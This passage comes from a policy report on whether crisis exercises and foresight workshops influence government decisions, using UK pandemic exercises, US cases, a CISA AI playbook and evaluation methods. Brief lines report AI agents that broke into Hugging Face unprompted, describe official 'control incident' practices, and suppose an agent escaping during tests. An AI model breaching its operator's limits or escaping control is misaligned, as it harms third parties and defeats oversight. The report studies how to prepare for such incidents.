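These findings reached the top of government. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, and the prime minister, Theresa May, noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. The subcommittee asked for a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to run a programme of work. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the main finding, that the UK's preparations were insufficient. The officials who drew up the board's work plan also left out three things ministers had agreed to look into: keeping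 non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and more radical ways to slow transmission.

The work then slowed. In August 2017 the official in charge of planning for civil emergencies warned that the programme lacked resources. In 2018 ministers delayed its completion by a year. Staff moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The ministerial subcommittee never met again. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring.

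A progress table from June 2020 lists 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete, so the government had carried out eight several months into the pandemic, and presumably no more than that when it began. The finished work included a draft pandemic bill and part of the planning for excess deaths, but the plans to expand health and social care were unfinished. Scotland did somewhat better and had completed 14 of the 22 when COVID-19 struck.

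Hallett concludes that governments concentrated on holding exercises and producing reports, which "became an end in themselves". The minutes, letters and progress table support this well. She also concludes that the UK would have been far better prepared if it had acted on what it learned from its exercises. That is plausible, but documents can't establish what would have happened.

### A scenario too narrow for the event

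Completing all 22 lessons would still have left large gaps. Cygnus dealt only with influenza, and because it began in week seven, participants could not practise stopping the virus early. AI crisis exercises that start after the harm has begun have the same weakness. Hallett found that no exercise in any of the four nations had tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new disease, so nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

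Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise earlier in 2016, came closer to what happened. Officials faced a simulated outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus, which grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The exercise ended with 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation.

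The health department was responsible for assigning these actions to people but never did. It did not complete the briefing or the quarantine plan. No one there considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how the UK might slow down a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during an outbreak in 2015. It then built isolation rooms and a network of laboratories, and in January 2020 it quickly found and isolated people with COVID-19. The contrast suggests that a real outbreak prompts a government to act more than an exercise does, but it involves only two countries, and their institutions are very different.

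### Less than five months' notice in the United States

Among American cases, critics most often cite Crimson Contagion, a series of four events between January and August 2019. The main one ran from 13 to 16 August and included local, state and federal officials as well as private organisations, according to a City of Chicago presentation (2019). In the scenario, tourists spread a pandemic influenza from China, and by day 47 officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. HuffPost, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reported that the Trump administration then did little about many of the lessons.

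Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglect than Cygnus because the government had little time to act on it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) in October and marked it "For Official Use Only". The final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020. Its first two headings under key findings are legal authorities and funding, both of which need action by Congress. The US public health agency learned of the new disease on 30 December 2019, according to a report by the majority on the Senate's homeland security committee, HSGAC (2022). Few governments could change a law and fund new capacity in the four and a half months between the exercise and that date.

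The longer American record is more worrying. The same Senate report describes decades of warnings from officials and experts about deficient planning. Democrats wrote it about a Republican administration's response, so its verdict on that administration calls for caution, but decades of warnings implicate both parties. Federal departments did have plans for biological incidents, and GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), from the audit office of Congress, describes a range of them.

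### Has the UK changed its practice?

Hallett recommended that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan that specifies who will do what. Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, is the first big test of these recommendations.

According to Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that reproduces parliamentary records, the exercise's three main days covered a pandemic's emergence (18 September), containment (9 October) and mitigation (30 October). Participants therefore had to deal with the early spread that Cygnus had skipped. The organisers used a single disease, but ministers said in UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the lessons would apply to other diseases.

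On 25 March 2026 the UK government published a new pandemic strategy that draws on early findings from Pegasus, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). Organisers hope for this kind of official link between an exercise and a decision. The strategy replaces the outdated 2011 influenza strategy, which the readiness board had failed to revise. One measure, listed in Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*, is to expand the ability to roll out population-wide testing. But the UK had already learned from COVID-19 that it needed this, so readers can't tell what Pegasus added until they see its findings.

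The full report is due in winter 2026. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, so a strict reading of Hallett's three-month limit would have required a report by early February 2026. A minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so the government can reply that the exercise was not over. On that reading, a winter report is roughly on time, although the lessons from the first day will be more than a year old, and an organiser could delay publication by adding phases.

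### Shell and the oil shock

Inquiries investigate disasters, so failures to act on an exercise are better documented than cases where an exercise led a government to prevent a crisis. Practitioners usually cite the oil company Shell as an example of success.

By Shell's account, its planners showed managers in the early 1970s that oil-producing countries had good reasons to limit output and that the price could jump. When it did in late 1973, Shell's managers had already considered this possibility, and they adapted faster than their competitors. Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team, gave the best-known account of its work in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985.

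Wack is a reliable source on what the planners told the managers, but less reliable on whether the scenarios made Shell more successful, because he was assessing his own team's work and already knew how events had turned out. Independent evidence would have to come from sources such as investment papers showing that Shell changed specific projects because of the scenarios, and from a comparison with what its rivals did at the same time.

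Without that comparison, luck is hard to rule out. Seven large companies dominated the international oil trade at the time. If scenarios were useless and all seven had equal chances, the one famous for its scenarios would still have had a one-in-seven chance of coming out best. If another company had come out best, business schools might now be teaching its planning method instead.

### From two exercises to an AI playbook

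A better-documented success began in June 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held an exercise with AI companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The exercise simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA used the results to write a playbook, then refined it through a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, as one participant recounts in Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises.

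CISA published the playbook in January 2025 and promised to update it regularly. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents and what the agency may do with that information.

This worked partly because CISA ran the exercises, wrote the playbook and had the authority to publish it, so no other institution had to act. That also makes it an easy case. Publishing a document costs a government far less than building a laboratory, and Hallett complained that the British government had produced too many documents.

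It is harder to say whether anyone has used the playbook since. Several companies praised it in CISA's announcement, and the Virginia Fusion Center, a state security centre, passed it on in *CISA Launches Playbook To Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*. Neither shows that a company followed it during an incident.

The clearest later use of the playbook came in May 2026, at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) takes its working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from the playbook. But the wording closely follows an existing US law on information security, so the exercises probably contributed little to it. The playbook is also not one of the seven existing resources the paper lists for discussion at the workshop.

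The definition has the same weakness as Cygnus. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) pointed out at the workshop that the definition covers AI as the target of an attack but not AI that deceives people on an attacker's behalf. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For Hugging Face this was a cyberattack, but the definition barely addresses what was unusual about it, that AI agents attacked without an outside criminal directing them.

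On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices that deal with this problem. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should voluntarily share details of such incidents with centres at NIST and the NSA, whereas the playbook directs them to CISA. A company whose agent attacks someone else's network may therefore have to work out which route applies during an emergency.

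No government or company appears to have officially cited an AI exercise as a reason for a decision in 2026. The October practices come closest, but they draw on the May workshop, established cybersecurity guidance and NIST's experience of testing AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The workshop consisted of presentations, a panel and group discussions, with no simulated crisis to manage. NIST may later use exercises to help find gaps in its guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. OpenAI has not said that any of its preparedness exercises changed a decision. Some exercises may have had effects that companies keep private.

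### Where uptake fails, and what organisers can do

The British records show six ways a lesson can get lost between the exercise and a decision. Organisers can try to prevent each one in how they set up a session, though the evidence for these remedies varies a good deal.

| Point of failure | British example | Design response | Support for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner | The health department never assigned the actions from Alice | Name one person for each action | A documented failure without owners, but no test of the remedy |
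| No budget | The programme after Cygnus lacked resources | Hold the session before a budget or law | Practitioners' advice, with indirect support from Yellowhammer |
| Secrecy | Local government did not see Cygnus's conclusions | Publish the findings | Testimony given in hindsight |
| Staff turnover | Both ministers who promised an update in 2018 had changed jobs by August 2019 | Have participants write down commitments at the close | Practitioners' advice |
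| Narrow scenario | Cygnus covered only influenza | Repeat the exercise with a different scenario | A documented gap, but earlier repeats changed little |
| A report replaces action | The same lessons came up in exercise after exercise | Have the decision-maker commission the session and answer for the result | Practitioners' advice, and Cygnus is a warning |

Cygnus is a warning because its follow-up included much of what practitioners recommend. The prime minister discussed the subject within four months, officials wrote down the lessons, and a board had a work plan with a deadline. But senior attention did not last, and once the board existed, Hancock could believe that somebody was dealing with the problem. Putting someone in charge of the work is therefore most useful when someone else checks, on a fixed date, whether it is done.

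Operation Yellowhammer offers some support for the advice about timing. Departure from the EU had a legal date, and the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff to prepare for it. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that this work helped the country deal with COVID-19, partly because it had improved knowledge of supply chains and stocks of medicines. They had been responsible for some of the work, so they had reason to defend it. Still, the EU deadline, which ministers could not ignore, attracted money and staff, while the pandemic programme, which had only its own deadline, lost them.

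The argument for publishing exercise reports relies mainly on witnesses like Mark Lloyd, who headed the Local Government Association. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums had taken part in Cygnus, and the association obtained the report through another body's legal action in 2020. It did not hear of Alice until 2022. Lloyd said that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". He may be right, but he was speaking with hindsight. Hallett lists the lack of openness only as a possible cause of inaction.

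Publication may also make officials less candid, so organisers should still keep speakers anonymous. Hallett would allow exceptions for national security. In an AI exercise, these could cover almost everything a minister needs others to know, so organisers should agree before the session which parts they will publish.

The UK had been repeating exercises for years. In 2003, after the country's first case of SARS, Exercise Shipshape drew attention to problems with contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Officials found many of the same problems again in 2016. A repeat exercise is useful if it starts by checking what was done about the problems found last time, and if it changes the scenario enough to expose a different gap. Hallett suggests letting a "red team" of outside experts challenge the plans for each exercise, which could help expose new gaps.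 It would probably not help with following up on earlier findings, because the organisers already knew what those were.

The science minister could apply most of this in the last ten minutes of her exercise in September. In an invented example, she writes down that a named deputy will bring her costed options for the testing body by 20 October, and that she will choose between them by 30 November. A treasury colleague attends, so the request is not a surprise in the budget talks. She also agrees to publish her choice and her reasons, and schedules a second exercise for the following autumn, about an AI agent that escapes during a company's internal tests. If she has changed jobs by then, her successor will still have the date, the written choice and an official who must explain what has happened since.

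## How can one tell whether an engagement affected a decision?

Suppose the science minister attends her exercise in September and announces a small testing team in November. The organisers may deserve some of the credit. But treasury officials may have proposed the same team in July, or a cyberattack in October may have convinced her.

An evaluator cannot observe what decision-makers would have done without the session, so she can only look for evidence that would probably be different if the session had not affected the decision.

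### Why attendance, satisfaction and citations are weak measures

Attendance is only the first step from a session to a lower risk, and knowing that participants were satisfied adds little. At the end of the Ottawa workshop, several participants said it was the first time such varied perspectives had come together on these topics, and they hoped the discussions would continue. That is encouraging, but officials can enjoy a session without changing anything they do. An official may also leave annoyed because the exercise exposed a gap in her plan, and then fix it the following week.

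Citations can miss real influence or suggest influence that did not occur. An official who picked up an idea in a closed session has little reason to name the session in a memo. A minister who has already decided may cite a foresight exercise to make the decision look well founded. In a 2008 article on foresight and policy-making, da Costa, Warnke and colleagues call this foresight's symbolic function, which is to indicate to the public that policy is based on rational information. Symbolic use need not be dishonest, since a scenario can be a good way to explain a decision made for other reasons.

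### What to record before the session

The evaluator starts by writing down the target decision, the options and what is expected to happen. For example, she could ask four people who know the ministry well, and who will not attend the engagement, how likely each option is. In an invented case, their estimates average 20% for a full testing body, 30% for a small team and 50% for neither.

If the minister then chooses the small team, the session may have influenced the decision, but a 30% forecast doesn't prove it, because the minister could have chosen the team anyway. If the forecasters had said 90%, the minister would probably have chosen it without the session. The forecast also gives the organisers something to check their memories against, since people who ran a session can easily come to believe that the decision was hopeless before they arrived.

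The evaluator should also keep a copy of the ministry's latest draft budget request and list in advance the traces that would count as evidence. Invented details in the scenario make useful traces. If the name of a fictional AI model appears in a treasury memo, somebody probably got it from the exercise or from a report about it.

### Surveys and follow-up

Participants fill in the before-and-after survey privately. It asks for their views of each future and how much they support each option, on a scale of 100. Code numbers let the evaluator match the two sets of answers without knowing who wrote them. A third survey at six months shows how much of any change has lasted. If only six of 15 officials reply, the evaluator has to report that, because enthusiasts are probably overrepresented among them.

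She then follows the commitments that participants made, at three points:

- At six months, she checks whether the minister received costed options and chose between them.
- At 12 months, a budget cycle has usually passed, so she can see whether the money arrived.
- At 24 months, she finds out whether the testing body has hired anyone and examined a model.

The evaluator should ask for documents at each point, because officials who are asked whether they followed up can nearly always think of something they did. She should also separate commitments that a ministry dropped for a stated reason from those that everyone forgot. For example, a ministry that drops its plan for a testing body because a neighbouring country offers to share its own should not be counted as failing to follow up.

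### Process tracing

In process tracing, the evaluator works out what evidence there would be if the engagement had influenced the decision, then looks for it. For each piece of evidence, she asks how likely it would be if the engagement had mattered and how likely if it had not.

Some evidence must exist for the claim to hold, and political scientists call checking for it a hoop test. If a draft from July already contains the small team with the same budget, the idea cannot have come from the session, although the session may have helped it get through treasury review.

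Other traces are rare but give strong evidence that the engagement had an effect, and are usually called smoking guns. One example is a memo that argues for the testing body by retelling the session's scenario, since little else would explain such a memo. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the engagement had no effect, because most conversations that influence a minister leave no memo behind.

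An evaluator can weigh traces informally, but numbers make her reasoning easier to check. All the figures in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, she puts the chance that the session pushed the ministry towards a testing body at 20%. She then learns two things:

1. The ministry created the body. This was 40% likely with a push from the session and 30% likely without one.
2. A ministerial memo uses the session's scenario to argue for the body. This was 30% likely with a push and 2% likely without one.

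It helps to imagine 1,000 ministries in the same position.

| Ministries that fit the evidence so far | With a push | Without a push | Chance of a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those that created the body | 80 | 240 | 25% |
| Those that also wrote such a memo | 24 | about 5 | 83% |

The memo raises the estimate far more than the body's creation does, because it is 15 times as likely with a push as without one, whereas many ministries would have created such a body anyway. Finding no such memo after searching every file would have lowered the estimate only from 25% to 19%.

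The result depends heavily on the 2%. Suppose ministries often use scenarios symbolically, or the organisers have published their scenarios, so that 20% of ministries without a push would write such a memo. The final estimate then drops from 83% to 33%. The memo's date therefore matters, because a draft that officials wrote while the choice was still open is much better evidence than a speech the minister gave after making it.

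The evaluator also has to consider how much each trace adds to the ones she has already counted. Five memos that copy the same paragraph provide little more evidence than one.

The 83% is the chance that the session contributed to the body, which is higher than the chance that the body would not exist without the session. Of the 200 ministries that got a push, 80 created the body. At the 30% rate, about 60 of those would have done so anyway, assuming that the session never puts a ministry off, which leaves about a quarter of the 80. If the same proportion holds for the 24 with a memo, only six owe their testing body to the session, which is six out of about 29, or 21%. The 21% is the relevant figure for a funder who wants to know what the money achieved, though an organiser could truthfully report an 83% chance of having contributed.

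### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis applies similar reasoning to the whole chain from the session to the decision. The evaluator writes out each step, lists other possible explanations for it, and gathers evidence on the step and the alternatives. She then looks for more evidence on the weakest step.

In the minister's case, either the exercise or a newspaper story may have prompted her to request a costed proposal, and the date of the request can help to distinguish the two. The treasury may have agreed because the colleague who attended the exercise spoke up for the testers, or because tax revenue came in higher than expected.

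The result is a reasoned account in which the session is usually one cause among several. Georghiou and Keenan's *Evaluation of national foresight activities* (2006) likewise describes foresight in general as only one of several influences on public policy.

The method's weakness is that a good writer can make almost any sequence of events look like a causal chain. It helps to write down the expected steps before the session. It also helps to ask a sceptic to write a rival account, in which the session changed nothing, and then check which account conflicts with more of the documents.

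### Comparison groups

Process tracing and contribution analysis examine one case at a time. To estimate the average effect of sessions, researchers need to compare institutions that had one with similar institutions that did not.

Staggered invitations are a fair way to create such a group. If 20 ministries want a session and the organisers can run only ten before the summer, they can draw lots for the early places and compare the two groups' decisions in September, before the other ten attend. The comparison is imperfect because ministries on the waiting list may put off a decision until after their session, which makes the early group look more active than it is, and because officials in the two groups talk to each other. Once the second group has attended, there is no comparison group left, so this design cannot measure effects at 24 months.

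Organisers who don't want to make any institution wait can give them all a session and assign each institution one of two scenarios at random. Comparing the two groups shows what difference the scenario makes, but not the effect of holding a session, because any effect the two scenarios share cancels out.

Both designs are limited by the small number of institutions. Suppose 20% of ministries would create a testing body anyway and a session raises this to 40%, a very large effect for a few hours' work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise (80% power), with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about 82 institutions in each group. If the institutions were national governments, researchers would have to recruit 164 of the 193 members of the United Nations. With 15 in each group, they could reliably detect only a rise as large as 20% to about 70%.

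Individual judgements are much easier to randomise, because each session supplies a dozen or more. Suppose officials rate their support for a testing body from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between two scenarios. They would need about 63 officials per group. If they also collected ratings before the session, and these predicted the later ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.7), they would need only about 33 per group. Five sessions of 15 officials would supply enough for both groups.

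The officials should read their scenarios and answer alone before any discussion, because one persuasive person can sway the whole group, and eight answers shaped by the same conversation are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones. Even a clear result would show only that a scenario changes what officials think, so the evaluator would still need process tracing to find out whether their ministries acted on it.

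### What evaluations of national foresight programmes add

Governments have run large foresight programmes for decades, mostly to guide research and innovation policy, and some have had them evaluated. Georghiou and Keenan present cases from the United Kingdom, Germany and Hungary and conclude that the right evaluation method depends on the evaluation's purpose and timing, and on whether it covers a single project or a whole programme.

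They favour evaluating "behavioural additionality", meaning how organisations behave differently because of a programme. The minister's officials, for example, might now consult independent testers before every budget, whatever happened to the original proposal. An evaluation limited to one target decision would miss that change.

A programme's purpose can also change while evaluators are still judging it against the old one. Georghiou, Keenan and Miles (2010) describe three cycles of the British programme in *Assessing the impact of the UK's evolving national foresight programme*. The programme began by setting priorities and building networks, and became a set of separate science-based projects that reached across government. Counting new contacts between companies and researchers would be reasonable in the first cycle, but it would miss the effect of a later project that gave one department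 the evidence it needed.

According to a review of evaluated national programmes published by the British innovation foundation Nesta, foresight usually affects innovation indirectly, through other policies. The best place to look for an engagement's effect is therefore in the decisions and policies that come between the session and any reduction in risk. By the time a new testing body, for example, has reduced any risk, so many other things will have happened that the effect of a two-hour session will be almost impossible to detect.

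The OECD (2023) describes an "impact gap" between foresight expertise and its use to meet policy goals, and it presents its proposals for closing the gap as hypotheses to test. A session on one budget decision would be a manageable way to test some of them, because the decision has a date, an owner and a short list of options, which a national programme rarely has.

### What happened after the Ottawa workshop?

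The Ottawa workshop shows how hard it is to evaluate an engagement when nobody planned the evaluation in advance. The published account by Cass-Beggs and da Mota names no target decision and reports no survey of participants' views before and after the workshop. An evaluator therefore has to start with later Canadian decisions and check whether the workshop influenced them.

The workshops may have influenced two government strategies. The government launched a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. On 29 October it published *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*, its first national security strategy in more than 20 years. Parts of both resemble what workshop participants had asked for.

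| Participants' request | Later government measure | Another plausible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI capabilities | C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, including model evaluations and the monitoring of emerging risks | Public concern about AI, voiced in a national consultation |
| Education of the public about AI | A national AI literacy initiative | A target of raising AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 |
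| Preparation for a full range of AI futures | Frontier AI listed as a challenge in the security strategy | Officials had worried about leaps in AI since at least 2023 |

The C$50 million figure comes from *Canada's AI For All Strategy* (Mondaq). The adoption target and the literacy initiative come from *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) presents its approach as what Canadians asked for in the consultation.

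The last row has the clearest rival explanation. The Privy Council Office, which co-hosted the workshop, had warned of unexpected leaps in AI capability and "moments of strategic surprise" nearly two years earlier, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023). Its concern therefore predated the workshop, though the workshop may have strengthened it.

None of the three matches is distinctive, since a government that had never heard of the workshop might well fund model evaluations and teach people about AI. It would be better evidence if one of the workshop's more unusual ideas appeared in policy. For example, one participant suggested a "Canada Food Guide for AI", after the country's advice on healthy eating. If the literacy initiative produced such a guide, an evaluator would have good reason to look for a workshop participant who had been involved. The measures announced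 so far, such as free courses and classroom learning kits, are much more ordinary.

An evaluator should also look for decisions that do not match what the engagement recommended. BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* reports that on the day the security strategy came out, the prime minister announced a C$1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. The investment does not contradict the workshop report, which also favours the adoption of reliable AI, but it gives little reason to think that the report's call to prevent AGI until the risk is tolerable had persuaded the government.

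The clearest mentions of the workshop come from advocates. In Policy Forum Politique, a Canadian publication where experts debate national security, Balkan Devlen cites the workshop and its main recommendation in criticising the June strategy for omitting the long-term risks of AI. If he is right about the strategy, his article is weak evidence that the workshop did not influence it. A public talk listed on Meetup also builds on the workshop report to argue that middle powers should form a coalition against global AI risks.

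The strategy may address security more than critics suggest. Policy Forum Politique, in a question to its experts, calls it "silent" on the subject, but Mondaq describes planned partnerships with security and intelligence agencies on cyberdefence and threat detection. *AI for All, Security for Whom?* (Eom, 2026) more accurately describes an industrial strategy written in the vocabulary of security.

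Similar advice reached Canadian politicians by other routes. A witness before a House of Commons committee urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists senators among the backers of a call for an international ban. Officials could also draw on Policy Horizons Canada's AI scenarios. If a minister starts to talk about superintelligence, any of these could be the reason.

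No Canadian government document appears to cite the workshop as a reason for a decision, but this is only weak evidence that the workshop had no effect. A thorough search would cover the full text of both strategies, committee transcripts and the Privy Council Office's briefing notes since April 2025. The evaluator would also interview the people who drafted the strategies and, before mentioning the workshop, ask where their ideas came from.

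According to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026), the government has promised follow-on plans in every area of the security strategy, proposals for new security legislation within a year, and a review of the whole security and intelligence system. The 24-month check would fall in March 2027, which is probably too early to cover some of these. The public record so far shows that the workshop has given advocates an argument, but not whether it has affected policy.

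### Harmful effects and decisions rightly left unchanged

The methods described so far measure influence, which can be harmful. If an exercise persuades the minister to pay for testers with money from a cyberdefence programme that was working well, an evaluator using process tracing will find that the exercise clearly contributed to the decision. At each follow-up, the evaluator should therefore ask what the ministry stopped doing to meet its new commitments. She should also ask whether anyone has misused what they learned, for example by passing on a weakness that the exercise exposed.

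To judge whether a decision was good, an evaluator can give outside experts the information the ministry had when it decided and ask them to grade its reasons. The experts should not know whether the minister had attended a session or how things turned out. If they know the outcome, they may praise a reckless choice that happened to end well.

Some sessions are useful even though they don't change a decision. Suppose the minister planned to fund neither testing option because she had no money. During the exercise she learns that an existing cyber agency could do most of the tests at a third of the cost. She still funds neither option, but she now has a better reason and knows what would change her mind. An evaluator who only counted changed decisions would score this session as a failure, and would give organisers an incentive to unsettle good plans. The evaluator should therefore ask the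 minister beforehand what she could learn that would justify keeping her current plan.

### Confidentiality, and organisers who evaluate themselves

Secrecy weakens negative findings much more than positive ones. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator can see only half of the ministry's memos, chosen more or less at random. If she finds one that uses the scenario, her estimate still rises to 83%. If she finds none, it falls only from 25% to 22%, because such a memo may be in the half she cannot see. An organiser who reports that "no evidence of influence was found" should therefore say how much of the file the evaluator could see.

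A small group makes anonymity difficult. If only one of 15 officials comes from the treasury, publishing the treasury's answers reveals who gave them, so the evaluator should publish results only for the whole group. She can read sensitive documents under a confidentiality agreement and report only what type of document she found, when officials wrote it and how strongly it supports the claim. She and the ministry need to agree on these terms before the session, since a ministry that dislikes the findings may later claim that the files are secret.

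Organisers often know a session better than any outsider, so their own evaluations can be useful. The Norwegian Research Council, for example, evaluated its own foresight initiative of 2003 to 2005, including its five projects. *Evaluating foresight in transnational research programming* (2017) points out that the results of an evaluation can feed into the design of the next round.

Georghiou and Keenan list accountability, justification and learning as motives for evaluation, and these can conflict. An organiser who needs to justify the next grant has an incentive to overlook failures. Self-evaluation would be awkward for the Ottawa workshop because both hosts have an interest in how the Canadian government's response looks. The Privy Council Office is part of that government, and CIGI has received support from it.

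The evaluator should therefore be an outsider whose contract guarantees publication whatever she finds. If the organisers can't afford one, they can at least ask a sceptic to set the probabilities for each trace before anyone opens the files. An organiser who had already found the memo would be tempted to choose a number like the 2% in the worked example.

### A one-page plan for a session of 15 officials

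This plan assumes a session in September and a decision by 30 November. With seven or eight officials per scenario, the randomised part can reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more, so it becomes useful only when the organisers pool the answers from about five such sessions.

| When | Task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | Write down the target decision, its owner, its date and the options. Save the ministry's current draft. Collect separate forecasts from four insiders who will not attend. | Outside evaluator |
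| Two weeks before | List the traces that would count as evidence, and how likely each is with and without an effect. | Evaluator and a sceptic |
| Two weeks before | Agree which files the evaluator may read and what she will publish. | Evaluator and ministry |
| Start of the session | Answer a ten-minute private survey. Read one of two scenarios, assigned by lot, and answer again before any discussion. | All 15 officials |
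| End of the session | Answer the survey a third time. Write down each commitment with a name and a date. | All 15 officials |
| 30 November | Record the decision and the reasons for it, including a decision to change nothing. Compare it with the forecasts. | Evaluator |
| Six months | Repeat the survey and check the commitments against documents. Search memos and drafts for the listed traces. | Evaluator |
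| 12 months | Check whether money and staff arrived. Ask what the ministry gave up for them. Have outside experts grade the reasons for the decision. | Evaluator and experts |
| 24 months | Check whether the testers have examined a model and whether anyone used the results. Publish the estimate, the rival explanations and the share of files that were open. | Evaluator |
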